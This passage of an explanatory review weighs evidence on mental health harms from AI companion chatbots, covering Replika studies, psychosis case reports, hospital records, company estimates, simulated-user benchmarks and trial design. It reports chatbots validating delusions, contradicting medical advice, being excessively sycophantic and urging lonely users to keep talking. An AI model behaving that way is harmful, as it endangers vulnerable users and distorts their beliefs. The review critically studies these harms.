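Yuan and colleagues combined their interviews with a much larger analysis of Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. The researchers compared this group with three others: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants.

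To make the groups comparable, the researchers calculated a propensity score for each person, which is the estimated probability of being a Replika user, based on how often they had posted earlier, the words they used and how much of their writing suggested loneliness, depression or grief. They sorted people into 100 bands by score and kept the 70 bands with enough people from each group. That left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. They then used difference-in-differences, as in the studies of product changes.

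| Language in posts | Result for Replika users relative to the comparison groups |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | Rose relative to all three, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points |
| Suicidal thoughts | Rose relative to all three, by 0.61 to 1.39 points |
| Depression | Rose relative to all three, by 1.28 to 1.83 points |
| Anxiety | Rose relative to two of the three |
| Focus on other people | Rose relative to all three |
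| Pleasantness of grief-related language | Rose relative to users of chatbots and voice assistants, but not other Reddit users |

The paper also reports the difference in loneliness as a relative increase of 63% to 106%. This sounds much larger than half a percentage point, probably because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with.

The apparent rise in loneliness may reflect a fall in the comparison groups. The published changes suggest that lonely language barely changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika might have stopped people from recovering as others did, the kind of harm that the trial of debriefing in burn patients suggested. But matching can produce the same pattern, as in the invented example with 1,000 people. To match the Replika users, the team needed movie fans and Alexa owners whose posts had been equally lonely.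 If many of those people were having an unusually bad year, their language would have returned to normal by the next year.

The date of the first post is an uncertain starting point, because people may have used Replika for months before writing about it. Starting there also places all of a person's posts in Replika communities in the second year. People who discuss loneliness in those communities may have found somewhere to talk about it without having become lonelier. For some users, the second year also included Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, so part of the increase in suicidal language may reflect losing a companion rather than using one.

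Finally, the outcomes come from automated classifiers, not diagnoses. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, but when a small share of posts is truly suicidal, they can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. In Yuan and colleagues' interviews, some people valued having a place to talk without judgment or said they had gained social confidence, while others described relying too much on the companion and withdrawing from people.

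### How these results compare with the trials

In both the trials and the surveys, low well-being may have led people to use chatbots more. Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the chatbot modes and topics they assigned, but people who chose to talk for longer had worse outcomes. The Character.AI researchers found that lower well-being was associated with heavier chatbot use at the time, but not directly with heavier use a year earlier.

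The sizes of the results are also compatible. An indirect association of 0.03 standard deviations would be too small to detect in the Replika trial, which could have missed effects of up to about 0.3. It is small even by the standards of Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial, although that trial compared two styles of chatbot, not heavier and lighter use.

In the deactivation experiment, people who gave up AI saw others in person more, which offers some support for displacement. But the participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much time an AI partner displaces.

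The findings conflict most clearly for Replika. In the randomized trial, three weeks of Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, while the Reddit analysis links Replika use to more expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts over a year. The trial is much stronger evidence about the average effect of a few weeks of light use on people who hadn't sought out a companion. Neither study can show whether using a companion heavily for a year causes harm. Folk and Dunn's results are also in some tension with experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness, although those experiments covered much shorter periods.

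A null result over a year doesn't rule out earlier effects. About half of the Character.AI users had been on the platform for more than a year before the first survey. If chatbots had already made them lonelier or happier, their starting scores would include the effect, and adjusting for those scores would remove it. To catch such changes, researchers need to reach people before they start, perhaps by measuring loneliness in a large group of adults who don't yet use companions and waiting for some of them to begin. The group would have to be very large because only a minority would.

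## Finding rare and severe harm

A large enough trial would detect if a companion app made its users slightly lonelier, but if the app drove one user in 10,000 into psychosis, the trial's averages would barely change. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them). To find harm this rare, researchers have to look for cases outside trials, then work out whether there are more than there would have been without AI.

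### What a trial with no cases can rule out

The month-long UK trial of relationship-seeking chatbots had 2,028 participants. Suppose that none of them became psychotic. If the true risk is p, the chance that all n participants escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives 3/2,028, or about 0.15%. The true risk could be zero, but a risk of 0.15% would mean about 150,000 cases among 100 million users.

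Even this bound holds only if the researchers know what happened to everyone, and 176 of the people who started the trial did not finish it. Someone admitted to a psychiatric hospital in the third week would probably have been among them, and might appear in the data only as a dropout.

A trial would have to be very large to detect such harm. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year, which is close to typical estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for a year.

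Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk, as the Skyrim trial did. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of chatbots as treatment usually have clinical oversight or special safeguards, while reports of severe harm mostly involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone. The review found 119 articles on mental health harms, only seven of which focused on psychosis.

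### Case reports

A case report can show how a crisis unfolded, especially when doctors have the chat log. *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first in the psychiatric literature, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The log shows a chatbot encouraging the belief and telling her she wasn't crazy. But she had also been sleeping too little and taking a prescription stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

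Other cases also have competing explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with a log of thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. When she asked about past lives, the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But by the time she reached the hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot contradicted medical advice during a drug-induced manic episode.

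The largest collection of accounts is less detailed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that people sent to a support group, 95 about themselves and 90 about someone else. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a death by suicide. The most common reason for using a chatbot was companionship, at 20%.

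Some of the accounts suggest lasting harm. Among the 84 that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. Thirty people still had symptoms when the report was written, and eight had recovered, but in most accounts it was unclear whether the symptoms had ended.

Nobody verified these stories, and the raters agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. It is also hard to know how many people were mentally well beforehand. About 55% of people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those writing about someone else, who may not have known about a diagnosis or thought to mention it. Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection" and make no claim about how common such harm is.

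News stories are an even more skewed sample. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a study of 71 articles about 36 mental health crises. According to Stuff, suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, but that proportion mostly reflects which crises journalists cover.

### The paper behind the October 2026 headlines

Harrison Dupré (October 2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reported on a paper under a headline saying that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The paper, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), reviews earlier work without adding new data, and proposes ways chatbots might do harm, such as strengthening a false belief by agreeing with it.

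The headline went further than the paper. The paper's sentence about "severe negative outcomes" cites three earlier works: a survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, which could not establish causation; a work on inappropriate chatbot responses to mental health problems; and one on emotional manipulation by companion apps. Maurich Novelli and colleagues write that "the risk is not that AI causes psychopathology directly" but that it amplifies existing vulnerabilities. They also cite Replika users who said the app had eased their suicidal thoughts.

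### Hospital and psychiatric records

Medical records are better evidence in that clinicians made the diagnoses and researchers know how many patients' records they searched. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis.

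The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and to set off symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 patients with psychosis had used AI in ordinary ways, such as searching for recipes.

Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users (18%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also take a fuller history from new patients, which would make them more likely to learn about chatbot use and record it.

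Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of records from nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Only 126 patients had notes that mentioned chatbots. The notes of 38 were compatible with harm from a chatbot, and 11 of these cases involved delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or feel less lonely. Many more patients must have used chatbots, but staff didn't routinely ask, so the study can't provide a rate of harm. An increase in recorded cases could also mean that more staff had heard of the problem.

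The Danish researchers stated that clinical notes are not evidence of a causal effect. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an incident database, drops this caution. Its AI-generated text states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides. Researchers who count such entries may be counting causal claims that the original researchers did not make.

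### Company figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) puts these shares at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

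Bergson and colleagues write that their own estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but the figures measure different things.

| Source | Share | People counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients whose notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis | About 3.4 years |
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients whose notes suggest any harm from a chatbot | About 2.8 years |
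| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | One week |

OpenAI's figures show how many people may be in crisis while using ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT caused the crisis. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

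The figures also depend on automated detection, which OpenAI acknowledges produces some false alarms. Suppose that 500 of a million users are psychotic or manic. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will find 400 real cases and about 300 false ones. The measured share will be 0.07%, although the true share is 0.05%, and nearly half of the people flagged will be neither psychotic nor manic.

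Detection can also fail in the other direction. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's warnings did not reach parents as intended. Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the company's estimates.

### Lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2024, alleging that her 14-year-old son's months of conversations with its chatbots had contributed to his death by suicide. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* among five suits over harm to young people that were settled in principle in January 2026.

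Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Companies settle cases they might lose, but they also settle weak ones to avoid cost and publicity, so a settlement is poor evidence either way. Other legal action continues, and in June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

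Lawsuits are most useful to researchers when they make complete chat logs and internal company documents public. Unlike a death certificate, a chat log can show whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because it depends on whether families find the conversations and lawyers think they can win.

### How drug safety researchers test a signal

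Drug regulators face a similar problem. A medicine that harms one patient in 20,000 may go on sale after trials with only a few thousand people. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and look for a signal, a pattern worth investigating. They have several ways to test whether the drug caused the harm.

The simplest method is to compare the number of cases with the number expected from the background rate. If 30 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, 100 million chatbot users would have about 30,000 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless. A few hundred reports therefore can't show an excess. The background rate also has to be for people of the same ages as the users. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at those ages.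 Comparing these users with the whole population would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

Researchers can also look for disproportionate reporting. Suppose that delusions feature in 100 of 200 complaints about chatbots (50%) but in 100 of 2,000 complaints about other apps (5%). Delusions would be ten times as common among the chatbot complaints. This would justify an investigation, but the ratio doesn't measure risk. After a month of headlines about "AI psychosis", families would be more likely to report delusions that involved a chatbot and less likely to report a late refund, which would raise the ratio even if the risk stayed the same.

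A case-control study is stronger because it doesn't rely on people to make a complaint. Researchers might ask 400 people with new psychosis and 1,600 similar people without it about their earlier chatbot use. If 60 of the first group and 128 of the second had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be about twice as high among those with psychosis:

(60 ÷ 340) ÷ (128 ÷ 1,472) ≈ 2.0

But the two groups may also differ in loneliness, drug use or family history. Researchers can control for some of these differences by comparing each person with themselves at different times.

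### A worked example with chatbot use and psychosis

In a case-crossover study, researchers compare what people did shortly before an illness began with what the same people did earlier. Imagine that 500 people with a first episode of psychosis agree to share their chatbot logs. The researchers would then:

1. Interview patients and families to date the first delusion. The date of hospital admission could be months too late.
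2. Define heavy use, for example as an average of more than two hours a day.
3. Compare the four weeks before the first delusion (the risk period) with four weeks three months earlier (the comparison period).
4. Count the people whose use differed between the two periods.

| Heavy chatbot use | People |
|---|---|
| In both periods | 60 |
| Only in the risk period | 60 |
| Only in the comparison period | 20 |
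| In neither period | 360 |

Only the 80 people whose use changed between the two periods contribute to the estimate. The odds ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 5.0. Genes, childhood and long-standing personality can't explain this result directly, because they were the same in both periods.

But chatbot use has been growing, so people would tend to use chatbots more in the later period anyway. The researchers therefore examine the same dates for 500 people of similar ages without psychosis. Suppose 45 were heavy users only in the later period and 30 only in the earlier one, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2, and the interval now runs from about 1.0 to 4.0.

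Early illness is a harder problem. For weeks or months before a first delusion, people often sleep badly, avoid friends and become preoccupied with strange ideas. Someone who is awake at night and no longer trusts their friends may well talk to a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who spent more evenings alone with AI after being diagnosed with psychosis.

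Suppose early symptoms caused the increase in chatbot use in 30 of the 60 people who were heavy users only in the risk period. Without those symptoms, the ratio would have been 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, the same as among people without psychosis. The apparent doubling of risk would then be entirely due to illness increasing chatbot use.

To check for this, the researchers could identify when sleep or behavior first changed and move both periods to before that date. They could also check whether late-night gaming and video watching rose as much as chatbot use did. If so, the illness was probably increasing screen time in general.

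Moving the periods earlier could hide a real harm, though. A chatbot might turn a vague suspicion into a fixed delusion even if it didn't start the illness, as Bergson and colleagues think happened in most of their cases. To test that, researchers would need to follow people with early symptoms and see whether those who use chatbots more get worse afterward.

The method is also unsuitable for slow effects. The 60 people who used chatbots heavily in both periods contribute nothing to the result, even if a year of heavy use had made them ill. This is a serious limitation because, among the 64 people in Morrin and colleagues' reports whose length of use was known, the median was 12 months.

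### Two readings of the severe cases

Some researchers think the cases reflect a real hazard. In 2023, before doctors had published any cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. The timing makes his prediction more convincing than an explanation found afterward. He says the Danish records support his hypothesis.

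Chat logs also show some chatbots encouraging beliefs that a friend would probably have questioned, which is a plausible way for harm to occur. The timing is consistent with this, since reported harms in Morrin and colleagues' collection were concentrated between April and September 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But the support group only began collecting reports in August 2025, and people may have been more likely to report recent events.

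On the other reading, most of these events would have happened anyway. With more than a billion people using AI, many will become psychotic or suicidal each year, and many of those will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. A man who would once have believed that his television was sending him messages may now believe that ChatGPT is. The delusions about AI in Vanderbilt patients with no documented chatbot use are consistent with this. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

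Both readings may be partly right. Based on the logs, it is fairly likely that chatbots have worsened some episodes that were already under way. There is much less evidence that they increase the number of people who become psychotic. The evidence on suicide is even harder to interpret, because a chatbot could contribute to some deaths and prevent others. Doctors and courts see the deaths, but someone a chatbot talked out of suicide may never tell anyone.

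### What would decide between them

National statistics could miss a substantial hazard. If 5% of adults use chatbots heavily and this doubles their risk of psychosis, the national rate rises by only 5%. In a country of six million people, that would mean about 90 extra cases a year on top of 1,800. Chance alone could easily move the total by 80, and a change in cannabis use could hide the increase or produce a similar one. The absence of a national surge is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but not against a doubling of risk among heavy users.

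Chat logs linked to medical records would be much more informative. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment histories. The study should help show whether heavy use or symptoms came first. To estimate risk, researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well, and from people who were distressed and recovered.

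Changes to chatbots could help separate cause from effect, because a user's early illness can't cause a company to release a new model. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare new psychosis diagnoses among users of ChatGPT and of other chatbots before and after the April 2025 update. Newer models offer another test. Transluce, an AI research organization, found in August 2026 that these models respond much better to users in obvious crisis in simulated conversations, though they still sometimes struggle with role-play about suicide.

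If chatbots contribute to psychosis, the risk should rise after heavy use that began before any symptoms. It should rise more than it does with gaming or video, and fall when a less sycophantic model replaces a more sycophantic one. These differences should be small or absent, after adjusting for age and early illness, if most cases would have happened anyway. Companies have the conversation logs and model release dates, and health services have the diagnoses, but researchers have barely begun studies that, with patients' consent, link these records.

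## What a developer can test before and after release

Before release, a company can test its chatbot for psychological harm by having a language model play the user. After release, it can scan real conversations for warning signs. Both methods are quick, but they mainly show how the chatbot behaves. The company has to ask people directly to find out how they are doing months after they stop using it.

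### A simulated month with a companion

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person to test another AI system. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated users aged 3 to 29 to imitate a month with an AI companion. Their three-part method is called Theater-Stage-Judge.

Theater supplies each user's persona and the events of each day. A persona includes a background, beliefs and a way of talking, and comes in versions with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability.

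Stage simulates a user and stores the user's feelings, such as separation anxiety, as numbers from 0 to 1. Each morning it turns these numbers into a private monologue that guides what the simulated user types. After up to seven exchanges, a language model reads the day's conversation and adjusts each number by at most 0.2. A simulated child's separation anxiety could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in two days.

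Judge, another language model, scores the companion's conduct each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a day scores 0 or 1, Judge checks earlier days for replies that may have led to the problem and takes a point off those days. For example, a companion that goes along with a child's hostile remark on day 2 can lose a point for that day if the conversation turns harmful on day 5. Three experts scored 100 episodes without seeing Judge's scores, and their consensus scores agreed fairly well with Judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

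The team tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 24 risks with three personas each, for a total of 432 simulated 30-day trials. The companions were better at following explicit safety rules than at responding to users who were becoming dependent on them. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, behaved worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs do not.

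### Why the 140-turn figure is doubtful

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate risk and that estimates become stable only after 140 turns, or 20 days at seven turns a day. They based this on the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its score on day 1. That share fell until about day 20 and then dropped only 1.4 more percentage points.

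However, this share would fall even if the companion's behavior never changed. If a companion were equally likely to score 3 or 4 on any day, half of its trials would start with a 4, and their average would drop permanently below 4 the first time it scored a 3. Trials that started with a 3 could never average less than 3. The share would go from 100% on day 1 to 75% on day 2 and about 51% on day 7, then level off at 50%. In the study, the share ended at 47% across the six models.

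The result is therefore weak evidence that companions become less safe as a relationship develops. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would be a better test. Long simulations are still worth running, because one day's score is noisy and some failures can only happen once the user and companion have a shared history.

### CompanionBench and other tests of conduct

For CompanionBench, Liu and colleagues trained a user simulator on hundreds of thousands of messages from real users, so it writes more like a person than an ordinary chatbot would. Each of its 500 personas has private information that it reveals only if the companion earns its trust. One persona, a woman, fears getting married because she expects to lose control of her life. She opens up if the companion recognizes that fear, but withdraws if it calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that she'll be happy, even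 though that reply sounds the warmest.

Each of 28 chatbots had one 20-turn conversation with every persona in both Chinese and English. On average, no chatbot got far beyond the middle of three layers of disclosure. The three models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom, which should concern developers of role-play products. But the benchmark has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how a good friend or counselor would score.

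CompanionBench's users probably sound more realistic than Theater-Stage-Judge's, but it covers only a single session, so it cannot test effects that build up over weeks. Theater-Stage-Judge covers a month, but a language model invents how the user changes during that time.

A third, much broader project, MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, presents results for ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests. A developer could act on that result before release. MIT Media Lab cautions that its scores do not directly measure effects on users.

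All three projects measure the chatbot's conduct. A companion that urges a lonely teenager to stay up talking has behaved badly whether or not the teenager is worse off a month later. To infer a lasting effect from such a test, we would have to assume that the simulated teenager changes as a real one would. If the language model that updates the simulated teenager's feelings was trained on many articles about people becoming dependent on chatbots, it may portray the teenager as dependent for that reason alone.

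### Checking simulated users against real people

Asking experts whether a simulated person seems realistic is a useful start. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) used 516 psychotherapy cases to represent patients as networks of linked thoughts, feelings and behaviors. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and on average rated them more authentic than patients from earlier simulators. But these ratings don't show whether the simulation would correctly predict how lonely a patient will be in six months.

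A stricter check is whether simulated users respond to the same things as real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back after 27.1% of each. It seemed to react mainly to whether the chatbot was factually right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two simulators based on Claude models came closer to the real gap between challenges and endorsements, but pushed back more often overall than real users did.

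Simulated users can also be too positive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators consistently gave more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators, so developers can't assume that a newer model will fix this.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that selection can confound results in an experiment on simulated users, as it can in an observational study. If researchers tell a language model to play a woman who talks to an AI partner for three hours a day, the model may portray a lonelier woman than if they had said ten minutes. The two women would then differ before the experiment began.

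Researchers could test the assumption about lasting change against the results of a real trial. *PRISM-X* (2026) did something similar for people's preferences between chatbots, by giving each participant a simulated twin with the same profile. For psychological effects, a team could create twins of the people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial and assign them to the same chatbots. If the assumption holds, the twins' separation distress should grow as much as the participants' did, and their emotional health, like the participants', should not differ between friendly and distant chatbots. A newer trial would be a fairer test, because the simulator's training data may include published results. Until simulators pass tests like this, developers can use them to find bad conduct and compare versions of a product, but not to estimate how many people it will harm.

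### Scanning real conversations

After release, a company can run classifiers on users' conversations. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 of these for OpenAI. Each is a language model instructed to answer one question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check for themes such as loneliness and dependence, and narrower ones then run only on the conversations where a related theme appears.

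The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. It also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations.

Among users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional content mostly stayed level or declined, but it increased for a minority. The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether ChatGPT or events in users' lives caused the increases. The declines are ambiguous too, because a user who starts confiding in a friend would look the same as one who moves to another companion app. Users who quit produce no further conversations to classify.

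By October 2025, OpenAI was publishing estimates for all of ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

### What users thought of disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to study about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments or leading them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users had Claude write messages to their romantic partners, then sent the messages word for word.

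Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in about 8% of them.

The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy because there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

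The team examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the user seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote and come back to say "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

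The lower ratings in the later cases don't show that users changed their minds over time, because nobody asked the same users twice. The team identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Someone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation would not be counted. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative because they suggest that a company can't rely on complaints to find this kind of harm.

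Anthropic itself recommends user interviews, analysis across multiple sessions and randomized trials as next steps.

### A follow-up study for a frightening role-play mode

Suppose a company has built a mode in which users play through frightening scenes, such as a kidnapping or a house fire. Tests with simulated users show that the chatbot stays within the limits users set and stops when asked. The company now wants to know whether playing these scenes leaves people better or worse off months later.

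The developer invites adult users to sign up for early access to a new mode, then randomly assigns them to get it immediately or wait. The study therefore compares people who all wanted access.

For four weeks, the first group can play two half-hour frightening scenes a week. The waiting group spends the same time on ordinary adventure stories with the same chatbot. Any later difference between the groups should come from the frightening content, not from role-play or time spent with an AI. To measure the effects of role-play itself, the company would need a third group that plays neither kind of story.

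After the four weeks, the developer closes the frightening mode to everyone in the study until the final survey a year later, so that the surveys measure lasting effects rather than the effects of current use. Some people will find similar scenes on other apps, so each survey has to include a question about that.

Before assigning anyone, the team screens out people who have recently been through a trauma, have symptoms that suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, have had psychosis or are currently suicidal. The debriefing trials suggest that very distressed people may be the most at risk from reliving an event. But screening also means the study can't show how the mode affects the people it excludes, and they will be able to use the mode if the company drops screening at release to make signing up easier.

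Participants answer the questionnaires described earlier once before they are assigned. They answer them again one week and one, three, six and twelve months after the four weeks end. The main outcome is post-traumatic symptoms at three months. The one-week survey records bad dreams and unwanted images that may soon fade. The later ones can detect harm that develops slowly, of the kind the burn trial suggested. The surveys also need to cover benefits, since some people may become more confident after facing a frightening scene.

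A participant who plays once, sleeps badly and deletes the app is especially important to the study, so the team keeps surveying her and counts her in her assigned group. It pays both groups the same amount for answering surveys, and nothing for playing, so that payment doesn't cause unequal dropout.

### How many people the study needs

Several effects in this field have been around 0.10 standard deviations, including the fall in loneliness among people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

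n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of size d, at 80%. With d = 0.10, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

The study also has to compare rates of deterioration. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

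n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 6% against 4%, this is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 per group.

These are the numbers of people who must answer the main survey, so the company has to recruit more to allow for dropout. If 30% drop out, it divides the required number by 0.7. Dropout may be higher. In the month-long ChatGPT trial reported by Phang and colleagues, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, a loss of 61%.

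| Difference to detect | Answers needed per group | Recruits per group if 30% are lost | Recruits per group if 61% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 | 2,240 | 4,100 |
| Deterioration of 6% against 4% | 1,860 | 2,660 | 4,800 |

To cover both outcomes if 30% of participants drop out, the company would need to recruit about 5,320 people in total. The extra recruits would make up for the lost precision but not for any bias from unequal dropout.

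### Deciding in advance how much harm is too much

The company needs to set a harm threshold before the first session, so that the results can't influence it. It might decide not to release the mode unless the study rules out 2 or more extra cases of deterioration per 100 people. That means the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to be below 2 percentage points.

This test is stricter than requiring no statistically significant difference, because a small enough study would almost always meet that requirement. If 1,860 people per group answered and 4% deteriorated in both groups, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 1.3 points, and the mode would pass. If 5% deteriorated with the frightening mode and 4% without it, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, and the mode would fail even though the difference would not be statistically significant.

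Setting the threshold at 2 percentage points is a value judgment. Among a million users, 2 percentage points is 20,000 people. We might accept that risk in a treatment that helps many others, but it is harder to accept in entertainment. Testing against a threshold of 1 percentage point would require about four times as many participants.

### Stopping early

People should start the study at different times so that the company can stop it before everyone has played the mode if the mode turns out to be harmful. The company could begin with 100 people per group, wait for their one-month results, and then enroll the rest over six months. If none of the first 100 players had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so this first stage can only catch common problems.

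Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no real difference and a team checks five times, stopping as soon as a result passes the usual 5% test, that chance is about 14% instead of 5%. Trials therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. One common rule is to stop early only if the difference is at least three times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance.

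Suppose 930 people in each group have answered the one-week survey, and 37 in the waiting group have deteriorated. Under this rule, the study would stop if at least 67 had deteriorated in the group with the frightening mode. With a lower limit of 2.5 standard errors, it would stop at 62. The lower limit seems more reasonable here because stopping an entertainment study by mistake deprives nobody of treatment. But some people feel worse for a week and then recover, so the rule could end a study of a mode that does no lasting harm.

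An independent board should make these decisions. It might include a trauma clinician and a statistician, neither with a financial interest in the company. Its members would see the results for each group, while the company's staff would not, and their contract would let them halt the study. They would also review every serious event, such as a psychiatric admission. If a participant reports suicidal plans, a clinician should call that day instead of waiting for the next check. Even this study would be too small to measure very rare harm, so the developer would need to monitor for it after release.

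### Random offers when people can choose

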